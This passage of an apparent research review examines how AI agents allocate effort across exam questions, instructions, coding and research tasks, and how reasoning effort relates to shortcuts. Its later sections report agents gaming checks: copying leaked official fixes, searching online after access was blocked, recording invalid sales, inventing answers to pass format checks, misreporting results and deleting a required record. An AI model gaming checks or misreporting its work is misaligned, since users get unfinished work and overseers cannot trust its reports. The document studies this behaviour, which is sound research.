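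The researchers then tried two simple schedulers on three models with the 20% budget. The first made the agent take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. The second added a limit on rechecking an answer that hadn't changed. At least one scheduler beat the agent's own choices in six of nine combinations of model and subject. If all three policies were equally good, one of the schedulers would come out on top two thirds of the time, so six of nine is what we would expect from chance.

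The programming results are more convincing. Both schedulers helped all three models, and the first raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10. In one contest, the unassisted agent used six of its seven actions on the first two problems and solved two in total. With the second scheduler, it tried all six problems and solved four. The researchers suggest that an agent can quickly learn from compiling and testing which programs are worth more effort, but learns much less from a brief attempt at a mathematics problem. The schedulers made Hy-3 considerably worse at abstract reasoning.

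### Plans made before starting

A model may also allocate badly because it can't predict how many tokens a problem will take. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested this by making models commit to a plan before solving anything. They gave a model about 30 problems, each worth one point, and a budget of half the tokens it had used to attempt them all earlier. The model had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, with a token allocation for each. They then scored the plan using the results of the earlier attempts.

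Their measure of efficiency is

(plan's score − random score) / (best possible score − random score)

where the random score comes from attempting the problems in random order. If a random order solves 8 problems and the best plan solves 16, a plan that solves 10 has an efficiency of 0.25. Across 20 models, 10 of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average was 0.10. The models' judgement about which problems to attempt first was therefore barely better than none. Extended reasoning made models more accurate at solving problems but didn't consistently improve their plans.

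The token allocations behind this figure were only suggestions. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also scored the same plans with binding allocations, so that a problem earned nothing if the plan gave it fewer tokens than the model had used on it before. Average efficiency fell to −0.60. Giving equal shares to the problems the models had chosen recovered 57% of the loss, so the models' estimates of how many tokens each problem needed were worse than no estimates.

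The negative figure exaggerates the failure because it is measured against a random order, which required no predictions of how many tokens each problem would take. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a model that knows it has only 2,000 tokens for a problem might solve it more briefly than it did without a limit. The models were mostly small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini.

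### Is it sensible to work in order?

These results suggest a defence of the models in the exams. If a model can't predict which questions need little reasoning, and all are worth the same, starting at the top is as good as any other order. Switching between questions can also waste effort, because a model that leaves a proof half finished gets no points for it and may have to repeat some of the work when it returns.

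The defence fails when questions are worth different numbers of points, because the prompt states those numbers. Suppose a model has time for five questions out of 20, with points drawn at random from 1 to 15, and has no information about their difficulty. The first five questions are worth a total of 40 points on average, while the five with the most points are worth about 67. Choosing by points alone would raise the expected score by about two thirds.

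*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* tests the defence directly in a condition that lists the hardest questions first and gives easier questions more points. A model could do well without estimating how much effort each question would take, because answering in descending order of points would recreate the easiest-first order. It also wouldn't have to abandon a question it had already started, since it could begin with the last one.

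Both versions of DeepSeek-V4 still largely worked through the questions in the order listed, and the questions' point values made little difference. Flash scored an average of 16 percentage points lower than on the same exams listed easiest first, and Pro scored 19 lower. The losses occurred at every exam length and ranged from 11 to 22 percentage points.

By contrast, the five smaller models' scores changed by less than 3 points. The smallest answered the questions in the listed order, but its scores were low in every arrangement of the exam. Most of the others changed their solving order. The table shows the correlation between solving order and listed order when the hardest questions came first.

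| Model | Hard questions worth more | Equal points | Easy questions worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

Within each row, the questions and their order are the same and only the points differ. When the valuable questions were at the end, four of the five models were much less likely to start at the top, and Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards. This contradicts the paper's general conclusion that models are insensitive to value. The models may respond to points only when the points form an obvious pattern or when the valuable questions also look easy. With random points, neither condition holds and the response nearly disappears.

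DeepSeek-V4 neglected whatever came last in the list. Rational inattention doesn't explain this, because it predicts that attention shifts towards whatever is worth more. A trained habit fits better, and the Qwen3 models seem to have a weaker version of it, which they can override when there is a clear reason to.

### Training a model to skip

If the habit comes from practising on one problem at a time, practice on shared budgets should weaken it. *ROI-Reasoning* tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on tests of three mathematics problems. The researchers first taught the model to label each problem before solving it. The labels were fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, more than 512, and not worth attempting. They then used reinforcement learning on whole tests, each with a limit of 1,024 tokens. A problem earned a reward only if the answer was correct and the label matched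 the number of tokens used.

The order of the problems strongly affected how many the untrained model solved. With 512 tokens, it solved an average of 0.55 problems when the easiest came first and 0.15 when a competition problem came first. After training, it solved 1.08 and 0.93, respectively. It had learned to stop working on the competition problem quickly and save its tokens for the other two.

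Better rationing explains only part of this improvement. With 4,096 tokens, far more than the model normally needed, training still raised the score from 21% to 38% on papers with the hard problem first. The model had therefore also become better at solving the problems or presenting its answers. At 512 tokens the gain was 26 percentage points, so perhaps 10 points came from coping with the tight budget.

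The labels were not essential either. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, with no cost predictions and no earlier fine-tuning, raised the score on the same papers from 0.15 to 0.51 at 512 tokens. At 1,024 tokens it did slightly better than the full method. Training on problems that share a token limit seems to be enough to teach a model much of what it needs.

*ROI-Reasoning* did not train the model to consider what a problem is worth. The researchers rescored its answers with three points for competition problems, two for medium ones and one for easy ones, and it still did well for its size. But the model never saw those points, and it had learned to skip the competition problems, which were now worth the most. To teach it to spend more effort on problems worth more, the researchers would have to show it point values that vary from one training exam to the next and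 base the reward on them.

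## Which parts of a single task agents leave out

Few studies directly test rational inattention within a single task, because the aspects of a task are harder to separate than exam questions and users rarely say how much each one is worth. Work on one aspect also often helps with another. In the closest experiments, researchers count how many instructions a model follows, have maintainers review code that passes its tests, or grade research work by hand. They don't tell the model what each aspect is worth. Some of these experiments do show whether the missing aspects took a lot of work, came late in the prompt or weren't covered by the check on the work, and whether the model can handle each one when asked to do only that.

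### Prompts with many instructions

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include between 10 and 500 given keywords. With 500 keywords, even the best models included only 68% of them. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, later repeated the test for its post *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* and found that 2026 models had improved roughly tenfold. The older models in the rerun still began to ignore instructions once there were more than about 100.

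According to Kutomanov's review of this research in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), most errors at high numbers of instructions were omissions. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed nearly every instruction up to a critical number and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 got steadily worse as the number of instructions grew.

Kutomanov also tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, on instructions that were as alike as possible. The model had to copy a meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. It made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about 18 when the replacements were as dense as possible. The rules were meaningless and all had the same form, so nothing marked one as more important than another, and the errors came from the load itself.

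A longer list of instructions also gives a model more chances to miss one, which makes complete success rarer even if the instructions don't compete. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several constraints, the share of program-checkable constraints that models satisfied stayed between 33.4% and 40.1% as the researchers added more. On tasks marked against a rubric, models satisfied 84% to 93% of the items, whatever the size of the task. If a model satisfies each item 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a list of five items 59% of the time, but a list of twenty only 12% of the time. A maintainer would see many more incomplete submissions, even though the model handled each item as well as before.

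*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules. According to Kutomanov's summary, almost no answers followed every rule once there were 80, regardless of the list's format. By the same arithmetic, a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 less than 2% of the time.

To find neglect, we therefore need the success rate for each instruction, with and without the others. The steady rates in *ComplexIF* are what we would expect if an agent could keep processing more information at the same effort per unit, while the decline in the keyword test looks more like a fixed budget. Kutomanov's review describes a similar decline in long conversations about images, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet always met a single requirement but met only 74% of the requirements when there were six. These results don't distinguish rational inattention from a simple memory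 limit, since a model with limited working memory would show the same decline even if it didn't weigh the value of each instruction.

In the same conversations, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share of requirements met by an average of 22.3 percentage points across three models. The models had been capable of meeting many of the requirements they missed. Repetition makes a requirement easier to find, which should reduce omissions if finding information takes effort. It may also signal that the user cares about the requirement, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models improved because the requirements were easier to find or because they seemed more important.

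### Late instructions and difficult ones

An agent that works down a list and runs out of attention should neglect the last items. Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared errors in the first and last thirds of the keyword list. Error rates were similar for short lists. With 150 to 200 keywords, models missed late keywords noticeably more often than early ones, but the difference faded in the longest lists.

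This pattern is consistent with rational inattention. Each keyword counted the same towards the score and took about the same effort to include, so a model that had to drop some could drop the late ones without scoring any lower. The exams with points test the theory better, because DeepSeek-V4 neglected late questions even when they were the most valuable.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models complied more often with earlier constraints, but that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models complied more often with later ones. Claude and Gemini models also did exceptionally well on the 19th constraint and much worse on the 20th, which a preference for either early or late instructions would not explain.

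*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no effect of position. With 2 to 12 constraints, position explained about 0.1% of the variation in whether models met them, and the direction of the effect changed with the number of constraints. But if these figures pool several models, some could meet early constraints more often and others late ones, and these effects could cancel out.

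The paper concludes that as constraints are added, which ones fail depends on their type, because some types demand more processing. We would expect the same from an agent that tries to limit its computation. But a constraint that takes a lot of processing may also fail when it is the only one. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that GPT-4o, given one instruction at a time, included a title every time and given keywords 98% of the time, but met a specific character count only 62% of the time. A wrong character count in response to a longer prompt could therefore have a cause other than neglect.

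Kutomanov's review also describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal that made the main task harder while keeping the side requirements simple. Models had to follow rules about the form of their answer while doing another task, which ranged from answering a question to solving a chain of arithmetic problems. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%. It fell most for requirements about the end of the answer, by up to 50%, and hardly fell for prohibitions. A prohibition takes no extra writing, whereas the model has to remember a required ending after finishing everything else. Compliance here depends on when the agent must carry out the instruction, which may be unrelated to where the instruction appears in the prompt. Documentation also often comes at the end of a coding task.

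The interference also went in the other direction. Adding a requirement about form reduced one model's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%, perhaps because the format left it too little room to write out its working. Most users presumably care more about the right answer than about its form, so this model lost the more important aspect.

How researchers check answers can also hide omissions. A language model judged that 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions met every instruction, but a program that checked the same requirements found that only 21.3% did. If developers train agents with a judge that lenient, the training does little to teach them to include everything.

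### Code that passes its tests

Coding tasks come with unwritten expectations. In METR's larger study of code review, four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by agents running five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected 32% of the human patches that the projects had accepted.

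Only some of these rejections were for things the tests didn't measure, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. Maintainers rejected other patches because the code didn't fix the problem or broke something elsewhere, which the tests were supposed to catch. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, one of the most common gaps in its smaller 2025 review. The study therefore doesn't measure how often agents neglect any one part of a task.

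GPT-5 produced substantially worse code by the maintainers' standards than Anthropic's models, and the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Every model had the same tasks and tests, so the differences must come from the models, most likely from their training. Trained habits or unrewarded work could explain them, but so could a higher λ for GPT-5.

Agents can probably handle some of the parts they leave out when asked for each one alone. When GPT-4o was given one style rule at a time in *When Instructions Multiply*, it always followed the rules to include a docstring (the short description at the start of a function), use the required indentation and add a licence notice. It kept lines within the length limit 86.8% of the time, followed a rule about the length of variable names 79.4% of the time, and followed the remaining rule 99.2% of the time. If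 these rates held when all six rules were given together, and errors were independent, GPT-4o would follow all six in about 68% of programs. Almost all the failures would come from the line-length and variable-name rules, which it sometimes breaks even when they are given alone.

These rates show that a model can write a docstring, but the docstring could be as vague as the one in the coding example. A proper measure of *p*(alone) would have a maintainer judge the documentation. METR's agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, and METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable patches.

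Security raises the same difficulty, because a function can pass every test and still be open to attack. An agent that leaves out a security check may not know about the attack, may have judged it unlikely, or may have learned in training to stop when the tests pass. Asking the same agent only whether the finished function is secure would help distinguish these explanations.

### When the budget seems to be running out

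An agent's choices depend on the budget it believes it has. In the four-aspect numerical example, an agent with 4 bits of attention studies the documentation, but an agent that believes it has only 1.5 bits ignores the documentation. If the second agent actually has 4 bits, it will submit incomplete work with more than half of its budget unused. To an observer, this looks like a poor allocation of attention, although it was the best choice for the budget the agent thought it had.

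Anthropic's warning about token budgets that are plainly too small describes a response of this kind, but it doesn't reveal which aspects go first.

A researcher could test this by changing only the countdown that the agent sees. Half the runs would show the true number of tokens left and the other half would show a quarter of it, with the same real limit in both. If the agent dropped low-value aspects when it saw the smaller number and kept valuable ones wherever they appeared in the instructions, that would support rational inattention. If it dropped whatever it had planned to do last, it would just be hurrying to finish. Each aspect would need a stated value, as in the exams.

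### First drafts in real research work

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to check and revise its work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested this by giving models tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first version of the study in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

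*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed and ran a small experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

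Reading a few of the empty runs would have taken little effort and might have changed the main conclusion, so an agent that doubted its set-up would have had good reason to read them. GPT-6 Astra may have been too confident in its set-up to check, may have been following a routine of running an experiment once and writing up the numbers, or may have been unable to recognise the flaw. Epoch did not give the results back to the model and ask only whether the set-up was sound, so *p*(alone) is unknown.

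Agents can also include too much. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with information it should have left out. It could make a basic chart. On a simpler task, it made acceptable ones so reliably that Epoch dropped the task from the study and now partly automates that step.

Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

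That preference could explain why they didn't revise. Suppose a first draft meets 65% of the requirements, and another pass would raise this to 80% for an effort worth 5 percentage points. Revising would bring a net gain of 10 points. But a model that believes its draft already meets 97% expects to gain at most 3 points, which wouldn't justify the effort, so it stops. Better judgement of its own work would help this model more than a larger budget, which it would leave unused.

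A simpler explanation, from the trained-habits view, is that the models had learned to submit when a draft was complete. One could test between the two explanations by telling the model that its draft meets only 65% of the requirements, without saying which ones. A model that had merely overrated its draft should then revise it.

### What is known about each omission

The table shows what these studies establish about each omission. "Outside the check" means the study's tests did not cover that aspect. A dash means that none of the studies tested the question. The edge-case figure comes from Patel and colleagues' experiment.

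| What goes missing | Low in value? | Costly? | Late? | Outside the check? | Handled when given alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from a long list | No, all count equally | No, all take similar effort | More errors on late ones at 150–200 keywords | No | 98% for GPT-4o |
| Requirements about the end of an answer | — | — | Late in the answer | No | — |
| Documentation and style in code | — | — | — | Yes | Docstring 100%, line length 87% for GPT-4o |
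| Edge cases nobody mentioned | — | — | Absent from the prompt | Yes | 91% repaired after a description; finding them unaided — |
| Revision of a first research draft | — | — | — | — | — |
| Work cut when a budget seems to be running out | — | — | — | — | — |

The gaps in the value column matter most for the theory. Its only entry comes from a test in which every instruction was worth the same, so it can't show whether models drop the least valuable ones. The evidence on unmeasured aspects is stronger, but a study's tests are not the rewards that a developer used in training. An aspect that METR's study didn't test could still have earned a reward during training.

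### Losing value after finding the answer

A missing or wrong result doesn't always mean that the agent failed to look or think. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, studied a task simple enough to show where each error arose. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters had to choose a bid in an auction. The prompt gave the value of the item to the bidder and a menu of five or seven bids, with the estimated chance of winning for each. The best bid is the one that maximises

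chance of winning × (value − bid)

Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder, and bids of $60, $70 and $80 have a 50%, 70% and 85% chance of winning. The expected profits are $20, $21 and $17, so the bidder should bid $70. A model can work this out from the prompt alone, and a calculator given these chances always gets the right answer.

Khaleti and colleagues built 216 such choices from eBay prices and another 216 from a simulated advertising market. They made each model reason for a fixed number of tokens, up to 768, and then asked for its answer. They scored each model by how much of the gap between its result without reasoning and the calculator's result it closed by reasoning. They also ran a program on each trace to find the source of the wrong answers. The table gives the eBay results, and its last three columns break down the gap that remained at 768 tokens.

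| Model | Lead recovered at 768 tokens | Lead recovered with up to 4,096 tokens | Best bid or full list not reached | Arithmetic errors | Best bid passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 85% | 99% | 46% | 5% | 48% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 42% | 91% | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 100% | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 100% | 73% | 4% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 100% | 79% | 3% | 18% |
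| Granite-3.2-8B | 65% | Not run | 17% | 22% | 61% |

The Qwen models lost mainly because the token limit cut them off before they had worked through the menu. The researchers imposed this limit, so these losses aren't evidence that the models cut corners on their own. The extra reasoning would have cost about one cent per decision, while even in the least profitable decision in the study, the best option had an expected profit of $1.75.

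In a "passed over" failure, the trace contains values for every bid and ranks the best one first, but the model answers with another. In the example, it would calculate $21 for the $70 bid and lower values for the others, then choose the $80 bid. Neither the difficulty of acquiring information nor a need to save tokens can explain this choice, because the model has already done the computation and the right letter takes no more tokens to write than the wrong one.

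Part of this loss came from how the researchers asked for the answer. They requested a letter before the model had marked the end of its thinking. When they closed the reasoning block first, Phi-4-mini-reasoning recovered 84% of the lead instead of about 42%. Its traces had usually stated the right choice already. With up to 4,096 tokens and no forced stopping point, five of the models recovered almost everything, so the interruption caused most of their omissions.

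Granite-3.2-8B is the clearest exception. It stopped on its own before 768 tokens in almost every decision, and closing the block made little difference. When it chose its own stopping point, it recovered 72% of the calculator's lead. Passing over the best bid after identifying it accounted for 55% of the remainder, or about 15% of the full lead. These are small models on an artificial task, and Khaleti and colleagues did not test whether frontier models make the same mistake.

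When the Qwen and DeepSeek models answered wrongly, they chose the highest bid on the menu 40% to 48% of the time, compared with about 18% if their wrong answers had been random. The researchers shuffled the menus, so the bid's place in the list doesn't explain this. The models seem to have preferred the bid most likely to win, even when their own figures showed that it was less profitable. In real auctions where the winner pays its own bid, this would benefit the seller.

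The researchers tried to fix this by telling the models to end by listing the expected profit of each option and then choose the largest, but this made things worse. With a limit of 768 tokens, Qwen3-8B's recovery fell by 22 percentage points because its lists grew longer and often didn't fit. Of its 107 new errors, 61 came from lists that the limit cut off.

Comparing each answer with the figures in the trace worked better. Khaleti and colleagues flagged every bid that disagreed with the ranking in the trace and replaced it with the calculator's choice, which raised the share of the lead recovered to between 84% and 100%. A maintainer could make a similar comparison with a coding agent. If the agent writes in its trace that an empty string will crash the function, but submits code that doesn't handle one, it found the edge case and failed to act on it. This check is only possible when the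 model's developer makes the reasoning trace available, which OpenAI does not.

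## Does more reasoning reduce shortcuts?

An agent that cuts corners to save tokens should cut fewer when it has less reason to save them. But it can also use extra tokens to search for ways around the check, and some of those ways take more reasoning than the task.

### Three routes past one check

Suppose an agent's payoff rises by 1 if it passes the check on a coding task and falls by *p* for each thousand tokens it uses. It has three ways to pass.

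| Route | Tokens | Chance of passing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious shortcut | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 − *p* |
| Honest work | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 10*p* |
| Hidden shortcut | 15,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 − 15*p* |

The obvious shortcut could be writing a function that returns the outputs the visible tests expect, and the hidden one could be finding a copy of the official solution. Finding the copy takes more tokens than solving the task honestly, so it is strictly specification gaming rather than a shortcut, but the agent still passes without doing what the user wanted.

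As the price of reasoning, *p*, falls, the agent stops taking shortcuts and then starts again. It takes the obvious shortcut when *p* is between 0.033 and 0.6, works honestly between 0.016 and 0.033, and takes the hidden shortcut below 0.016. This is because honest work is better than the obvious shortcut only when *p* is below 0.033, and better than the hidden one only when *p* is above 0.016. Above 0.6, no route is worth taking.

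A hard token cap produces the same sequence. If there is no penalty for using tokens up to the cap, the agent takes the obvious shortcut when the cap is below 10,000, works honestly between 10,000 and 15,000, and takes the hidden shortcut from 15,000 upwards. An experiment with only two effort settings could show that extra reasoning reduces shortcuts, increases them or makes no difference, depending on where the two settings fall.

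As in rational inattention, doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving the price. At a price of 0.02, the agent works honestly when passing is worth 1 but takes the hidden shortcut when passing is worth 2.

A mild penalty can keep shortcuts from returning. Suppose that taking either shortcut carries an expected loss of 0.1, because someone may audit the work or because training has made the agent reluctant to cheat. The hidden shortcut is then worth 0.88 − 15*p*, which is less than honest work at every value of *p*. The obvious shortcut is still the best option when *p* is above 0.044. In this example, the penalty stops the cheating that takes a lot of reasoning but hardly affects the kind that takes little.

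### Agents that look up the answer

Coding benchmarks often use real bugs from public projects, whose history may contain the official fix. Sun and colleagues compared effort settings across eight models on four benchmarks and found this leak in one of them, SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of the 44 tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high, the highest setting they tried.

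The researchers then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Sol still tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort. Its solve rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and the other seven models also solved fewer tasks at their highest settings.

Closing the leak also changed how much a higher effort setting helped. The table shows how many more of the 44 tasks each model solved at its highest setting than at its lowest setting with reasoning on.

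| Model | Extra tasks solved, leak open | Extra tasks solved, leak closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | −3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | −5 |
| Inkling | 21 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11 | 8 |

On average, agents passed about 11 more tasks at higher effort when the leak was open, but fewer than 4 more when it was closed. Much of the apparent benefit of reasoning on this benchmark therefore came from finding leaked answers.

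Sol often looked at the official fix when it didn't need to. At extra-high effort it read the fix on 33 tasks, but it solved only eight fewer tasks when the leak was closed. In one task, Sol with reasoning switched off repaired the code from the bug report alone. At extra-high effort it did the same work, then found the official fix, overwrote its own file with it and confirmed that the two versions matched. The extra-high run cost 5.3 times as much.

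The hidden route in the example can describe this behaviour if 10,000 of its 15,000 tokens go to honest work and 5,000 to finding and copying the official answer. The last 5,000 tokens raise the chance of passing from 0.9 to 0.98, which is worthwhile when 5*p* is less than 0.08, or *p* is below 0.016. When *p* is that low, it makes sense for the agent to copy the answer even if it has probably solved the problem already.

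Sun and colleagues ran each coding task only once at each setting, so a difference of two or three tasks in the table could be chance. The increase from 7 to 33 tasks in which Sol read the fix is far too large to be chance. They also counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, which penalises high effort. An agent may also have honest uses for a project's history or the internet. All the authors worked at Together AI, Sun as an intern. The company sells access to open models, so it has a commercial interest in how users choose between models and settings.

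A second company, the coding-tool maker Cursor, found a similar leak. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) compares models' scores on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without access to the history and the internet. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost without that access.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
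| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | — |

Both Claude models depended on the leak less at medium effort than at low, and more at the top settings. This resembles the dip in the three-route example, but the comparison was made after the results were known, and Jain gives no error bars. The dip for Opus 4.8 is only 1.4 points. The example also requires separating two kinds of shortcut, which Jain's measure can't do because it records only the total loss from closing every source of answers.

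In Jain's test, most of the benefit of extra effort remained after the leaks were closed. From low to max effort, Opus 4.8 gained 11.7 points with the leaks open and 7.7 with them closed. Cursor also tested its own model, which lost 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, the largest drop in the study. Jain also reports that models tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, an instruction that a user who wants a thorough job might well give.

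### What else the extra effort buys

Higher effort also leads agents to check their own work more, which should reduce neglect. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs. With the leak closed, all eight models checked more at their highest effort setting than at their lowest, both on tasks they solved at both settings and on tasks they failed at both. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both settings, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

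More checking doesn't help if the agent checks the wrong thing. In one terminal task, Sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the grader's check. Sol passed the same task at low effort. In another task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort cleaned a repository so thoroughly that it deleted a record the task required it to keep.

These habits are expensive. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the average cost at the highest effort was up to 42 times the cost at the lowest. Switching reasoning off could also raise costs. On such tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per run with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the extra calls made runs without reasoning 4.6 times as expensive.

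Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and rerunning the task at the highest only if the first attempt fails a check. For every model on every benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest setting. On terminal tasks, it raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. When models instead chose their own setting after reading the task description, they did no better overall than when the setting was chosen at random.

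Part of the improvement comes from having a second try. On a separate set of 113 coding tasks with four runs at each setting, Sol succeeded 76.8% of the time when it went from low effort to extra-high, and 79.9% when it could make two attempts at extra-high, which cost about 60% more.

The policy also needs a check that an agent can't easily fool. Suppose a low-effort agent takes the obvious shortcut from the example, and a high-effort rerun does honest work. The shortcut passes the check on 60% of tasks, so those tasks are never rerun. The rerun solves 90% of the remaining 40%. The user sees a success rate of 96%, but only 36% of the tasks are really done. Honest work on every task would have completed 90%.

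### Gaming outside code repositories

Agents can game tasks that have no hidden answer to find. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. In another, a data-entry agent finds an empty file where one of its tasks should be. It can either report the problem or make up an answer that passes a format check.

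The researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. For a model that had gamed 10% of the time, that would mean gaming 13% to 27% of the time after training. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Since these models had trained largely on mathematics and code, the pattern suggests that they learned something specific to such tasks, as the trained-habits and unrewarded-work views would predict.

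The effect of effort was weaker. All six models tested at both low and high effort gamed more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time. However, every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. In the sales task, Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

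Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 also ran with no reasoning, and this condition had the highest rate of gaming or tied for the highest. For these two models, a little reasoning reduced gaming or left it about the same, and reasoning beyond that increased it.

The three-route example can reproduce that pattern, but it wasn't a prediction. Nobody measured how many tokens each route took before running the experiment, and with freely chosen numbers the example could fit a steady rise or fall as easily as a dip. The example also doesn't fit the experiment's settings very well. In at least four of the eight, no honest answer could achieve the target, because the task description was missing, a test expected the wrong output or the quota was out of reach. If honest work never passes, an agent that cares only about passing should game the task whenever its reasoning budget allows, with no range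 in between where it works honestly.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which reasoning gives a model that games by instinct a chance to reconsider, but helps a model that games on purpose work out how. Both effects could occur in the same model, with the first dominating when it reasons briefly and the second when it reasons at length. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

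To test the example, a researcher would first measure each route, calculate the range of budgets in which the model should act honestly, and then run the model at five or more budgets inside and outside that range. If gaming rose and fell at budgets well away from the predicted limits, the model would not be weighing the routes as the example assumes.

Reasoning effort may matter less than which model a user picks. *CheatBench* (2026) measured cheating across several categories of task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 11.2%, while GPT-6 Sol reached 71.9% and Grok 4.7 reached 77.9%. Token prices are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. It is more plausible that training makes some models more reluctant to cheat than others, and that this reluctance acts like the expected loss of 0.1 in the example. Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating substantially,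 though it made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more.

### Harder and longer tasks

If the honest route in the example had only a 0.5 chance of passing, it would never be the best choice, because the obvious shortcut would use fewer tokens and be more likely to work. If the honest route instead took 30,000 tokens, the hidden shortcut would be better at every price. More capable models should therefore game less on tasks they can now solve, but keep gaming those they can't.

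In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, models that solved more problems generally gamed them less, but the paper could not rule out that gaming had only moved to harder tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents exploited loopholes more often when tasks had more linked steps. The rate jumped sharply at five steps and then levelled off. The increase was steeper for models trained mainly with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

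In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), most agents first tried to solve the problem honestly, then looked for the official answer when they got stuck, mostly on the hardest problems. They looked even though Gui had removed every copy of the answer. Gui regards this as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers did leak.

An agent that weighs expected gains against token use could behave the same way if it doesn't know that the answer is gone. Suppose it has finished an honest attempt, a search takes 5,000 tokens, and it thinks there is an even chance of finding a fix that passes with probability 0.98. If it is 90% confident in its own work, the search adds 0.04 to its chance of passing and is worthwhile only when *p* is below 0.008. If it is 40% confident, the search adds 0.29 and is worthwhile when *p* is below 0.058. So it searches mainly on hard problems, and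 it learns only afterwards that the search was useless.

A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by truthfully telling agents at the start that no copy of the answer exists. An agent that weighs the effort of searching against the likely benefit should stop searching if it believes this, while one that searches out of habit would probably continue.

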